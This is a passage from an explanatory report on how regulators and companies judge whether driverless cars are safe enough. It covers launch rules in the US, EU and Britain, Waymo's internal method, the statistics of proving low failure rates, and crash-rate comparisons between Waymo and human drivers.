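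Zhang and colleagues want to replace them with a model trained on millions of vehicle and pedestrian movements filmed by drones. The model would cover more situations, but ordinary traffic includes careless drivers, so somebody would still have to decide which driving to imitate. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method for doing this, in which expert assessors rate human drivers and engineers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges. So far, researchers have tried it only for keeping a safe distance on motorways.

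### Unreasonable risk in the United States

In 1966 the US Congress passed a law to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of road accidents, deaths and injuries, but the law set no numerical limit for that risk. NHTSA writes safety standards under this law, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. The agency does not approve designs before sale.

US federal safety standards for vehicles cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. A company that adds such a system to a car that already meets the standards can launch it without showing any federal official how often the car is likely to crash. A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the standards, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

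NHTSA's main power is to investigate suspected defects after launch and order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Companies usually recall their vehicles before the agency orders it, as Waymo did over school buses. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use can amount to a defect. The United States therefore sets no average safety level that a company must beat before launch, but regulators can penalise particular failures afterwards. A good company can start sooner than it could in Europe, but if a company misjudges the safety of its cars, the public may discover the problem before the company or the regulator does.

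The federal approach may change. In early 2026 a House committee considered the SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require companies to prepare a safety case. The United States also supports the new UN rules. A parallel version, called a global technical regulation, suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it would bind American companies only if NHTSA adopted it. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the "center of gravity" of the draft UN rules.

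Some states are stricter. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before a company can test or deploy driverless cars, and a second agency licenses companies to carry paying passengers. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to comply. California added these rules in response to complaints from police and firefighters.

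### How Waymo decides to launch

Federal law leaves the decision to companies, so their internal standards matter a great deal. Waymo has published its method for deciding whether a new software release is free of unreasonable risk. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as organised around three groups of hazards. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Operational hazards come from running the service, as when requests for help overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during San Francisco's power cut.

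Besides crash rates, Waymo's reviewers consider matters such as whether its cars follow traffic rules, how they behave around pedestrians and emergency workers, and how the software performs in simulated emergencies. In those simulations, Waymo compares its cars with its model of a driver who is always attentive. In 2022 it reported results from simulated reconstructions of real crashes, in which the car or the model replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. This comparison is more demanding than one with the average driver, but Waymo designed the model, ran the simulations and published the results.

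International car safety standards define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas. A company that applies this definition has to judge what the public would accept while it has a commercial interest in launching. Waymo's managers can set a stricter limit than any regulator, but they can also change that limit.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

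A safety case makes this kind of judgement easier to examine. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company might claim that its car avoids pedestrians at night at least as well as a careful driver. It could argue that the sensors detect people early enough for the car to stop, and support this with results from test tracks, simulations and public roads. A reviewer can challenge any step, perhaps by asking how many of the tests took place in heavy rain.

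Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the kind of evidence a company needs depends on the requirement. If a regulation specifies a following distance, the company can list every test and mark each as a pass or a fail. If it requires the car to avoid all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, the company must first argue which collisions those are. For vaguer rules, such as one requiring a car to aim for stable movement so as not to confuse other drivers, the company can only demonstrate how the car responds. The company must also show that its simulators and other tools are accurate enough to trust.

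UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, explains how to build and assess a safety case for an automated vehicle. Koopman led the work on it. The standard prompts companies to consider hazards they might otherwise forget and to explain any they leave out. It sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could follow it and accept very different levels of risk. The standard is useful because an outsider can see which level each company chose and why.

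### Who checks the decision

The table compares the main regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Type of threshold | Main evidence | Who decides before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No more risk than manual driving; an optional figure of one death per 10 million hours | Safety documents, audit, required scenarios and tests | A national approval authority |
| Britain (not yet fully in force) | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver; safer roads overall | Type approval and an assessment of driving behaviour | The transport secretary |
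| UN regulation (not yet in force) | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Safety case, audited management system and tests | A national approval authority |
| US federal law | No unreasonable risk, with no number | The manufacturer's own certification that the equipment meets the standards | The manufacturer |
| California | State permit conditions | Permit applications and reports from testing | State agencies |
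| Waymo's own method | No unreasonable risk, judged by several criteria | Simulations, tests and driving records | Waymo's managers |

Even when a public authority decides whether to approve a driverless car, it relies heavily on the manufacturer. European authorities assess the company's safety argument with targeted spot checks and tests, and verify that the company follows the processes it describes, but they do not repeat all its work. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, runs most of the tests and remains responsible for safety after approval. Boeing's misjudgement of MCAS illustrates the risk of relying on the manufacturer in this way.

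More independent testing would help. Liu and colleagues, most of them engineers at the University of Michigan, point out that driverless cars have no systematic programme of outside tests, and they propose one with two parts. In the first, similar to a driving test for people, the car would face known situations of increasing difficulty. In the second, it would drive in simulated traffic where dangerous events happen much more often than on real roads. The testers would then correct the results mathematically to estimate the true crash rate. They would not need access to the company's software. The accuracy of their estimate would depend on how realistic the simulated traffic was, but the company would no longer control both the test and the result.

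## How much operation it takes to prove a failure rate

How much a driving record can prove about a car's safety depends on how rare the failure is and how far the fleet has driven. Independent tests would matter less if a company could prove its car safe by driving it. People who would accept any car that beats human drivers assume that its record can show whether it does. For the worst failures, aviation regulators gave up on that kind of proof and judge the aircraft's design instead.

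### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

A clean record never rules out a high rate completely, but the longer it lasts, the more luck a dangerous fleet would have needed to achieve it. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a record this good would occur only 5% of the time:

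e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile, a result known as the rule of three. A fleet that has driven 3 million miles without a death has shown only that its death rate is below about one per million miles, which is 90 times the US rate for 2025.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one fleet in 20 would have such a clean record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this fleet is safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the cars beforehand.

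The calculation still works after a death, but the bound is higher. The last column of the table gives the distance a fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 705 million |

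Regulators would have to set the distance in advance. If a company checked its record every week and stopped at the first pass, an unsafe fleet would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

### RAND's "Driving to Safety"

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. To show that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

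Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Cars exactly as safe as the average driver would average three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of none. Cars twice as safe would probably still have at least one death, since their chance of none is 22%. For cars five times as safe, the chance is 55%.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. If human drivers cause H deaths per mile and the cars really cause λ, the distance needed is

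n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

Suppose cars that are no safer than people must have at most a 5% chance of passing a road test, and cars that really are safer must have an 80% chance. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a hundred test cars. If they are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

For cars that are 10% safer, the formula gives 51 billion miles. This is a problem for the 10% policy in RAND's model of waiting, because before selling any cars, no company could show from deaths alone that it had met the threshold.

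Kalra and Paddock add that the death rate for human drivers could fall during such a long test, as it did from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A fleet could therefore match the old rate and still have a higher death rate than human drivers do by the end of the test.

Fleets have grown much faster than RAND assumed. Waymo reported in 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in 16 months. The table uses this pace and the rule of three to show what several proposed thresholds for driverless cars would require, assuming nobody dies.

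| Death rate to be shown | Miles without a death | Years at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than US drivers in 2025 | 272 million | 1.3 |
| The EU's optional figure, at 30 mph | 900 million | 4 |
| A fifth of the US rate | 1.4 billion | 7 |
| A tenth of the US rate | 2.7 billion | 13 |
| One in a billion per hour, at 30 mph | 90 billion | 430 |

However, Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds. They argued that companies could not demonstrate that their cars were safe by driving them before release, and Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after release.

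### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the distance in the first row of the table. If nobody had died, Waymo could just about claim that its cars were no deadlier than the average American driver.

A Texas lawyer's tally, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026.

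The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo car had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. Waymo said a human-driven SUV then hit them at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car; the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver.

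The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, at 1:21 am on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*, an empty Waymo car had slowed to 8 miles per hour, with its indicator on, to turn into a car park, and was giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The 18-year-old rider fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) identifies that car's driver as a 19-year-old who had been in a bar.

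The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that, according to police, a man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo car travelling the other way. EVwire reports that, according to Waymo, its car had been going about 24 miles per hour and began to slow when it detected him 150 feet ahead. Reyes says the car was going about 5 miles per hour at contact.

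Only the first two crashes belong with the 271.3 million miles, because the Dallas crash happened after June and in a city that the total leaves out. Each killed one person, so the rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, a third lower than the national rate. But with so few deaths, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from a twelfth to more than twice as deadly as the average driver. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths over this distance.

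Waymo says it has too few miles to test its rate of fatal crashes separately, so it reports them together with crashes that cause serious injuries. Collecting more data on human drivers would not help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths in Waymo's data.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. If two human-driven cars collide, national statistics count one crash and the miles of both cars, but a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average, the 2024 rate of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles means that 1.65 vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, average human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would be expected to be in four to five fatal crashes instead of three. They would still do as well as Waymo by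 luck about 17% of the time.

Leaving out crashes in which Waymo's car did nothing wrong, such as when it was waiting at a red light, is legitimate if the human benchmark leaves out blameless crashes too. The published accounts do not blame Waymo's car for any of the three crashes, although Reyes cautions that they do not settle the cause, and much of the detail comes from Waymo. If every fatal crash were the fault of exactly one driver, average drivers would have caused about three over Waymo's distance, and the chance of causing none would be 5%, the usual limit for statistical significance. But pedestrians and motorcyclists cause some fatal crashes, so the real benchmark is lower and the evidence is weaker.

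Driving since June has not made the death rate much clearer. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's total would have reached about 360 million by early December. Three deaths over that distance give a rate of 0.83 per 100 million miles, with an interval from 0.17 to 2.4. On 16 November, a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). If that crash proved fatal, the estimate would rise to 1.1, the same as the national average. Because one crash can change the estimate this much, it should not be used to decide whether a fleet stays on the road.

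Outsiders cannot do even this much for other companies, because federal crash reports do not include miles driven. Reyes counts 1,434 crashes of automated vehicles from June 2025 to July 2026, 1,200 of them involving Waymo, but without mileage nobody can tell whether that share is high or low. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for a better federal monitoring system.

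### One in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one per billion flight hours, is far harder to demonstrate. The rule of three requires three billion hours, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. All the airliners in Boeing's statistics together would need 38 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

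Two papers from 1993 examined whether software engineers could get around this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concluded that they could not. One proposed method was to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers correct faults, then extrapolate the trend. But at a failure rate of one in a billion, the faults that matter hardly ever cause a failure, so the extrapolation would have to go far beyond any data.

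Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the majority could outvote a version that made a mistake. Butler and Finelli objected that this works only if the versions fail independently, and that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates. Checking that two programs almost never fail together takes as long as testing the finished system.

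Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using probabilities for what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it this chance of running for another s hours:

t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run perfectly for a year has an even chance of running perfectly for the next year, and the same is true for any other length of time. If an aircraft type will fly 60 million hours in its lifetime, the one-in-a-billion limit implies roughly a 94% chance that its software will never fail catastrophically. To be that sure, an observer would first need to see 940 million hours of perfect operation.

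Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and analysis of the system's structure. Combining all the evidence let engineers demonstrate a lower failure rate, but still one far above one in a billion. They argued that nobody can demonstrate a rate that low, not that such software is unsafe.

An acceptable failure rate is easier to prove for driverless cars than for airliners, because people drive much less safely than airliners fly. A large fleet can record enough driving to prove a death rate close to that of human drivers. The stricter the standard the public demands, the more the case for a car's safety has to depend on evidence other than deaths.

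### Counting milder crashes

The most obvious alternative to counting deaths is to count a more common kind of harm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths, but only 161 million to show the same reduction in injuries. Waymo's cars have driven that far, with many fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmarks.

This supports a conclusion about deaths only if injury crashes are as likely to be fatal when a computer is driving as when a person is. On US roads in 2024 there was one fatal crash for every 46 injury crashes. If a driverless fleet had 80% fewer injury crashes, but each was five times as likely to be fatal, it would kill as many people as human drivers do.

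Waymo points out that its cars eliminate speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Such a car might therefore prevent an even larger share of deaths than of injuries. But a machine could also handle everyday traffic very well and still have a rare fault that appears only at high speed, where a single crash is often fatal.

Waymo's own record is too small to settle this yet. Its figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or worse, two of them fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish what share of serious crashes are fatal, and other people's vehicles did most of the damage in both fatal ones, so the high share is not good evidence that Waymo's cars drive badly. Milder crashes are good evidence that a fleet is not much worse than human drivers, but weaker evidence of exactly how many lives it saves.

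### Simulation and staged scenarios

A company can use simulation to test its software in dangerous situations that would take years to encounter on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

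This is useful evidence that the cars do not repeat people's worst mistakes. But reconstructions of human crashes leave out the crashes that only a machine would have, such as the one in which a Cruise car lost track of the pedestrian underneath it.

The simulated traffic that Liu and colleagues propose can reveal new failures as well. Its extra dangers are a response to what they call the "curse of rarity": with realistic traffic, even a simulator would waste billions of miles on uneventful driving. To correct for the extra dangers, they give each resulting crash less weight:

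weight of a crash = chance of the event in real traffic ÷ chance in the simulator

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles on real roads and once every 10 miles in the simulator. Because cut-ins are 1,000 times as frequent in the simulator, each crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the car has 20 of these crashes in a million simulated miles, its estimated rate is 2 per 100 million real miles. At that rate, it would take a billion miles on the road, on average, to observe 20 of them.

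If drivers actually cut in once every 2,000 miles, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any hazard the designers never thought of, such as a flooded lane. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a simulator has to reproduce ordinary traffic accurately as well as emergencies.

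Staged tests on a track avoid some of these errors, because the car, its sensors and the wet road are all real. The rule of three applies to these tests too. If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in 3,000 trials without a failure, its chance of failing in such a trial is probably below one in 1,000. If pedestrians step out like that once every 100,000 miles, the car would hit fewer than one pedestrian per 100 million miles.

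That greatly reduces the testing needed, but only for one danger. The 3,000 trials also have to vary as real encounters do, with different clothing, lighting, speeds and parked cars. Repeating the same trial 3,000 times would show little more than that the car behaves consistently. A track test also misses dangers that nobody thought to include, and driving for a long time on public roads is a good way to expose those.

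### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three gives a carefully engineered car and a student's prototype the same upper bound on the death rate if both have driven a million miles without a death. Bayesian methods instead start with how confident the assessor was in the car's safety before the road test, called the prior, and update it as the miles accumulate.

The danger is that an assessor can choose a prior that produces the desired answer. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), developed a cautious version for driverless cars. The assessor does not have to describe every possible failure rate, only to state a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then fills in the rest as pessimistically as that statement allows. For a record with no failures, the worst case is that a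 car that misses the target is only just worse than the acceptable limit p, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose the limit is the national death rate and the target is a tenth of it. An assessor who is already 90% sure, from earlier evidence, that the car meets the target needs 75 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it meets the limit, compared with 272 million under the rule of three. But an assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 297 million, slightly more than under the rule of three, because the method makes such conservative assumptions about everything the assessor has not stated.

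An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no road test at all, which is the weak point of this approach. When failures are very rare, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, so the evidence behind the prior matters more than the operating record. That evidence comes from design analysis, simulation and track tests, each of which has gaps. Boeing would have expressed great confidence in the 737 MAX before October 2018, and the aircraft would have passed an assessment that started from that confidence.

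The Bayesian approach is still better than ignoring earlier evidence, because it makes the assessor state a number that others can challenge. A regulator could ask why the company is 90% sure rather than 60%, and calculate how many more miles the lower figure would require. The approach also gives companies a reason to do good engineering before they put cars on the road.

### Whether old miles still count

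All these calculations assume that the car being judged is the same one that drove the miles, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. The company argues that splitting the record would leave too few miles per release for a meaningful comparison, and that researchers similarly combine data from several manufacturers when they study automatic braking. About 170 million of the 271 million miles also date from after July 2025, so recent driving carries the most weight.

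Combining releases is reasonable for measuring what Waymo's cars have done so far, but much less convincing as a forecast for the next release. The version that caused the school bus violations drove roughly 15 million miles. If it had been ten times as deadly as the average driver, it would have had about a one in five chance of being replaced before anyone died. Even if one or two people had died, the combined record would have changed only slightly.

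At 4 million miles a week, a software release would have to stay in use unchanged for 68 weeks without a death to show, on its own record, that its death rate is as low as the national rate. Nobody should want that, because the company couldn't correct faults during that time. A regulator who wants both improvement and proof has to accept some evidence from earlier versions and decide how much of it to count.

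If a regulator is 95% sure that the old version was safe enough and 90% sure that the update made nothing worse, a simple rule is to multiply the two figures, so the old record supports only about 86% confidence in the new version. The company can raise the second figure by running the new software through every recorded incident and every earlier test, but not to 100%, because these checks may miss faults that the update introduced.

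New hardware raises the same question. The car in the Tempe crash was a Jaguar with Waymo's fifth-generation system. In October, Waymo (2026) announced another version of a different vehicle, the Ojai, due to begin carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. If its sensors sit in different places, it has different blind spots. Miles driven in the Jaguars remain good evidence of how the company makes decisions, but not of what the new car's sensors can detect.

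A driving record also doesn't transfer completely to new places. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo (2026) began service in Dallas in February and opened it to everyone on 4 August. Expanding from Austin to Dallas is a smaller change than expanding to a snowy city, so more of the earlier evidence should apply there.

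For a self-driving car, starting to drive on motorways is a bigger change than starting in most new cities. Waymo has driven few miles on motorways, and its published comparisons cover only surface streets. A crash at 65 miles per hour involves almost five times the energy of one at 30. According to the AI Incident Database, 13 Waymo cars reportedly entered closed or active motorway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area between 11 April and 18 May 2026, and allegedly continued at motorway speeds. Waymo had driven more in these two areas than anywhere else, but its record on surface streets there had not indicated that this might happen.

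Companies can limit the harm from a bad release even though they cannot rule one out. If a new version were ten times as deadly as the average driver and Waymo installed it in every car at once, it would kill someone about every two weeks. If Waymo installed it in 5% of the fleet first, the first death would be expected after about 45 weeks, giving engineers much more time to notice the fault from near misses and minor crashes.

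## What the crash records of driverless cars show

Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, so researchers compare injuries, airbag deployments and ordinary collisions. Waymo's cars have now had enough of these for a meaningful comparison. There is strong evidence that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, and some of that evidence now comes from outside Waymo. Outsiders can't reach any conclusion about other operators because they lack the mileage figures.

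### Which crashes companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes on public roads if their automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. At first the order covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds, which are now closer to those for human drivers.

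Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage ($1,000 in California and Texas), and many don't report it even then. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged a human driver would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo reported 372 crashes on public roads with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles, and 64 of them met that test. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles in police records. Comparing that rate with all 372 of Waymo's crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, is very misleading, because it makes Waymo's cars appear to crash 83% more often than people by including crashes that a human driver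 would not have reported.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crash rate per mile had fallen. Waymo had 219 crashes there in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, and more than 80% injured nobody, according to KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026). It drove 5 million miles in the city in 2024 and about 62 million in the next 18 months. The rate fell from roughly 14 crashes per million miles to fewer than 7. If these counts come from federal reports, some of the fall may be due to the higher reporting thresholds of June 2025.

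### Building the human benchmark

A human benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in similar conditions. Researchers start with police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where the driverless cars operate. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and includes only passenger vehicles.

The next step is to allow for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so 100 recorded crashes represent about 147 real ones:

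100 ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 147

Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injury crashes in general. It does not correct its benchmarks for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, so those benchmarks probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Location can matter even more. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so they average 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of locations would average 5.2. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would therefore be 7% worse than the city average but 42% better than human drivers with that mix. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark in this way, using the share of its miles driven in each small area.

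As with fatal crashes, researchers have to count the vehicles involved instead of the crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

The table covers Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles. The counts in the first three rows are derived from the published reductions. The intervals, calculated here from the counts, account for chance variation in Waymo's record but assume that the human benchmark is exactly right.

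| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

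An 82% reduction means that Waymo's cars have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average human driver. By this measure, they would satisfy even people who want driverless cars to be five times as safe as human drivers.

The improvement varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Human drivers would also have had 72 injury crashes that involved no other vehicle, such as running into a tree, while Waymo had 2. But Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes compared with an expected 169, only 48% fewer. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little to stop someone driving into it from behind.

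The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles, with the largest reduction at intersections. The latest figures use the same methods over almost five times the distance, and the overall results have been stable. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers the miles up to the end of March, the first three reductions in the table were 94%, 82% and 82%. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes there, said that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions.

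### The insurance claims study

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against its cars with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. These were liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the party they blame, so they come closer than crash counts to measuring who was at fault.

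The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. A second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

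The second study also tested whether Waymo's advantage came from comparing new cars with old ones. Swiss Re repeated the comparison using only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. A human-driven car built in 2026 might do better than one from 2021, but it would have to do far better to change the conclusion.

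### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, published a comparison of crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called it some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than people.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed those that happened off public roads, took place while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as when a parking gate hit a car. They also removed two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

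The three researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. Waymo's cars had 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with nobody at the wheel.

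| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. In Austin, Waymo had driven too few miles to show whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers. It had 2 crashes in about 560,000 miles, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. Its true crash rate there could be anywhere from one-eighth to almost four times the human rate.

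Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes. This figure is based on 14 crashes and leaves out 7 in which it was unknown whether anyone was hurt. If all 7 injured someone, the reduction would be 72%.

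The weakest part of the study is the judgement about which crashes people would report. If only the "yes" cases count, Waymo had 25 crashes, 88% fewer than human drivers. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if people would have reported 203 of the 372 crashes, more than three times the number the researchers chose.

Teoh and colleagues checked their method by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal records. They found such signs in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases, and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. That is doubtful, because these percentages imply that about 180 of the 736 crashes involved police, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. If police involvement were the test, and the same percentages applied to Waymo's driverless cars, those cars would have had about 83 crashes. That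 is still a large reduction, 59%, but its size depends on which crashes are counted.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The Institute's 68% includes minor collisions that a person would report, while Waymo's 82% covers only crashes in which someone reported an injury.

| | Waymo | Insurance Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
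| Main measure | Injury and airbag crashes | Any crash a person would report |
| Allowance for unreported crashes | Raises the human injury count | Removes minor Waymo crashes |
| Human drivers in the comparison | Weighted towards the places where Waymo drives | Average for the whole urban area |

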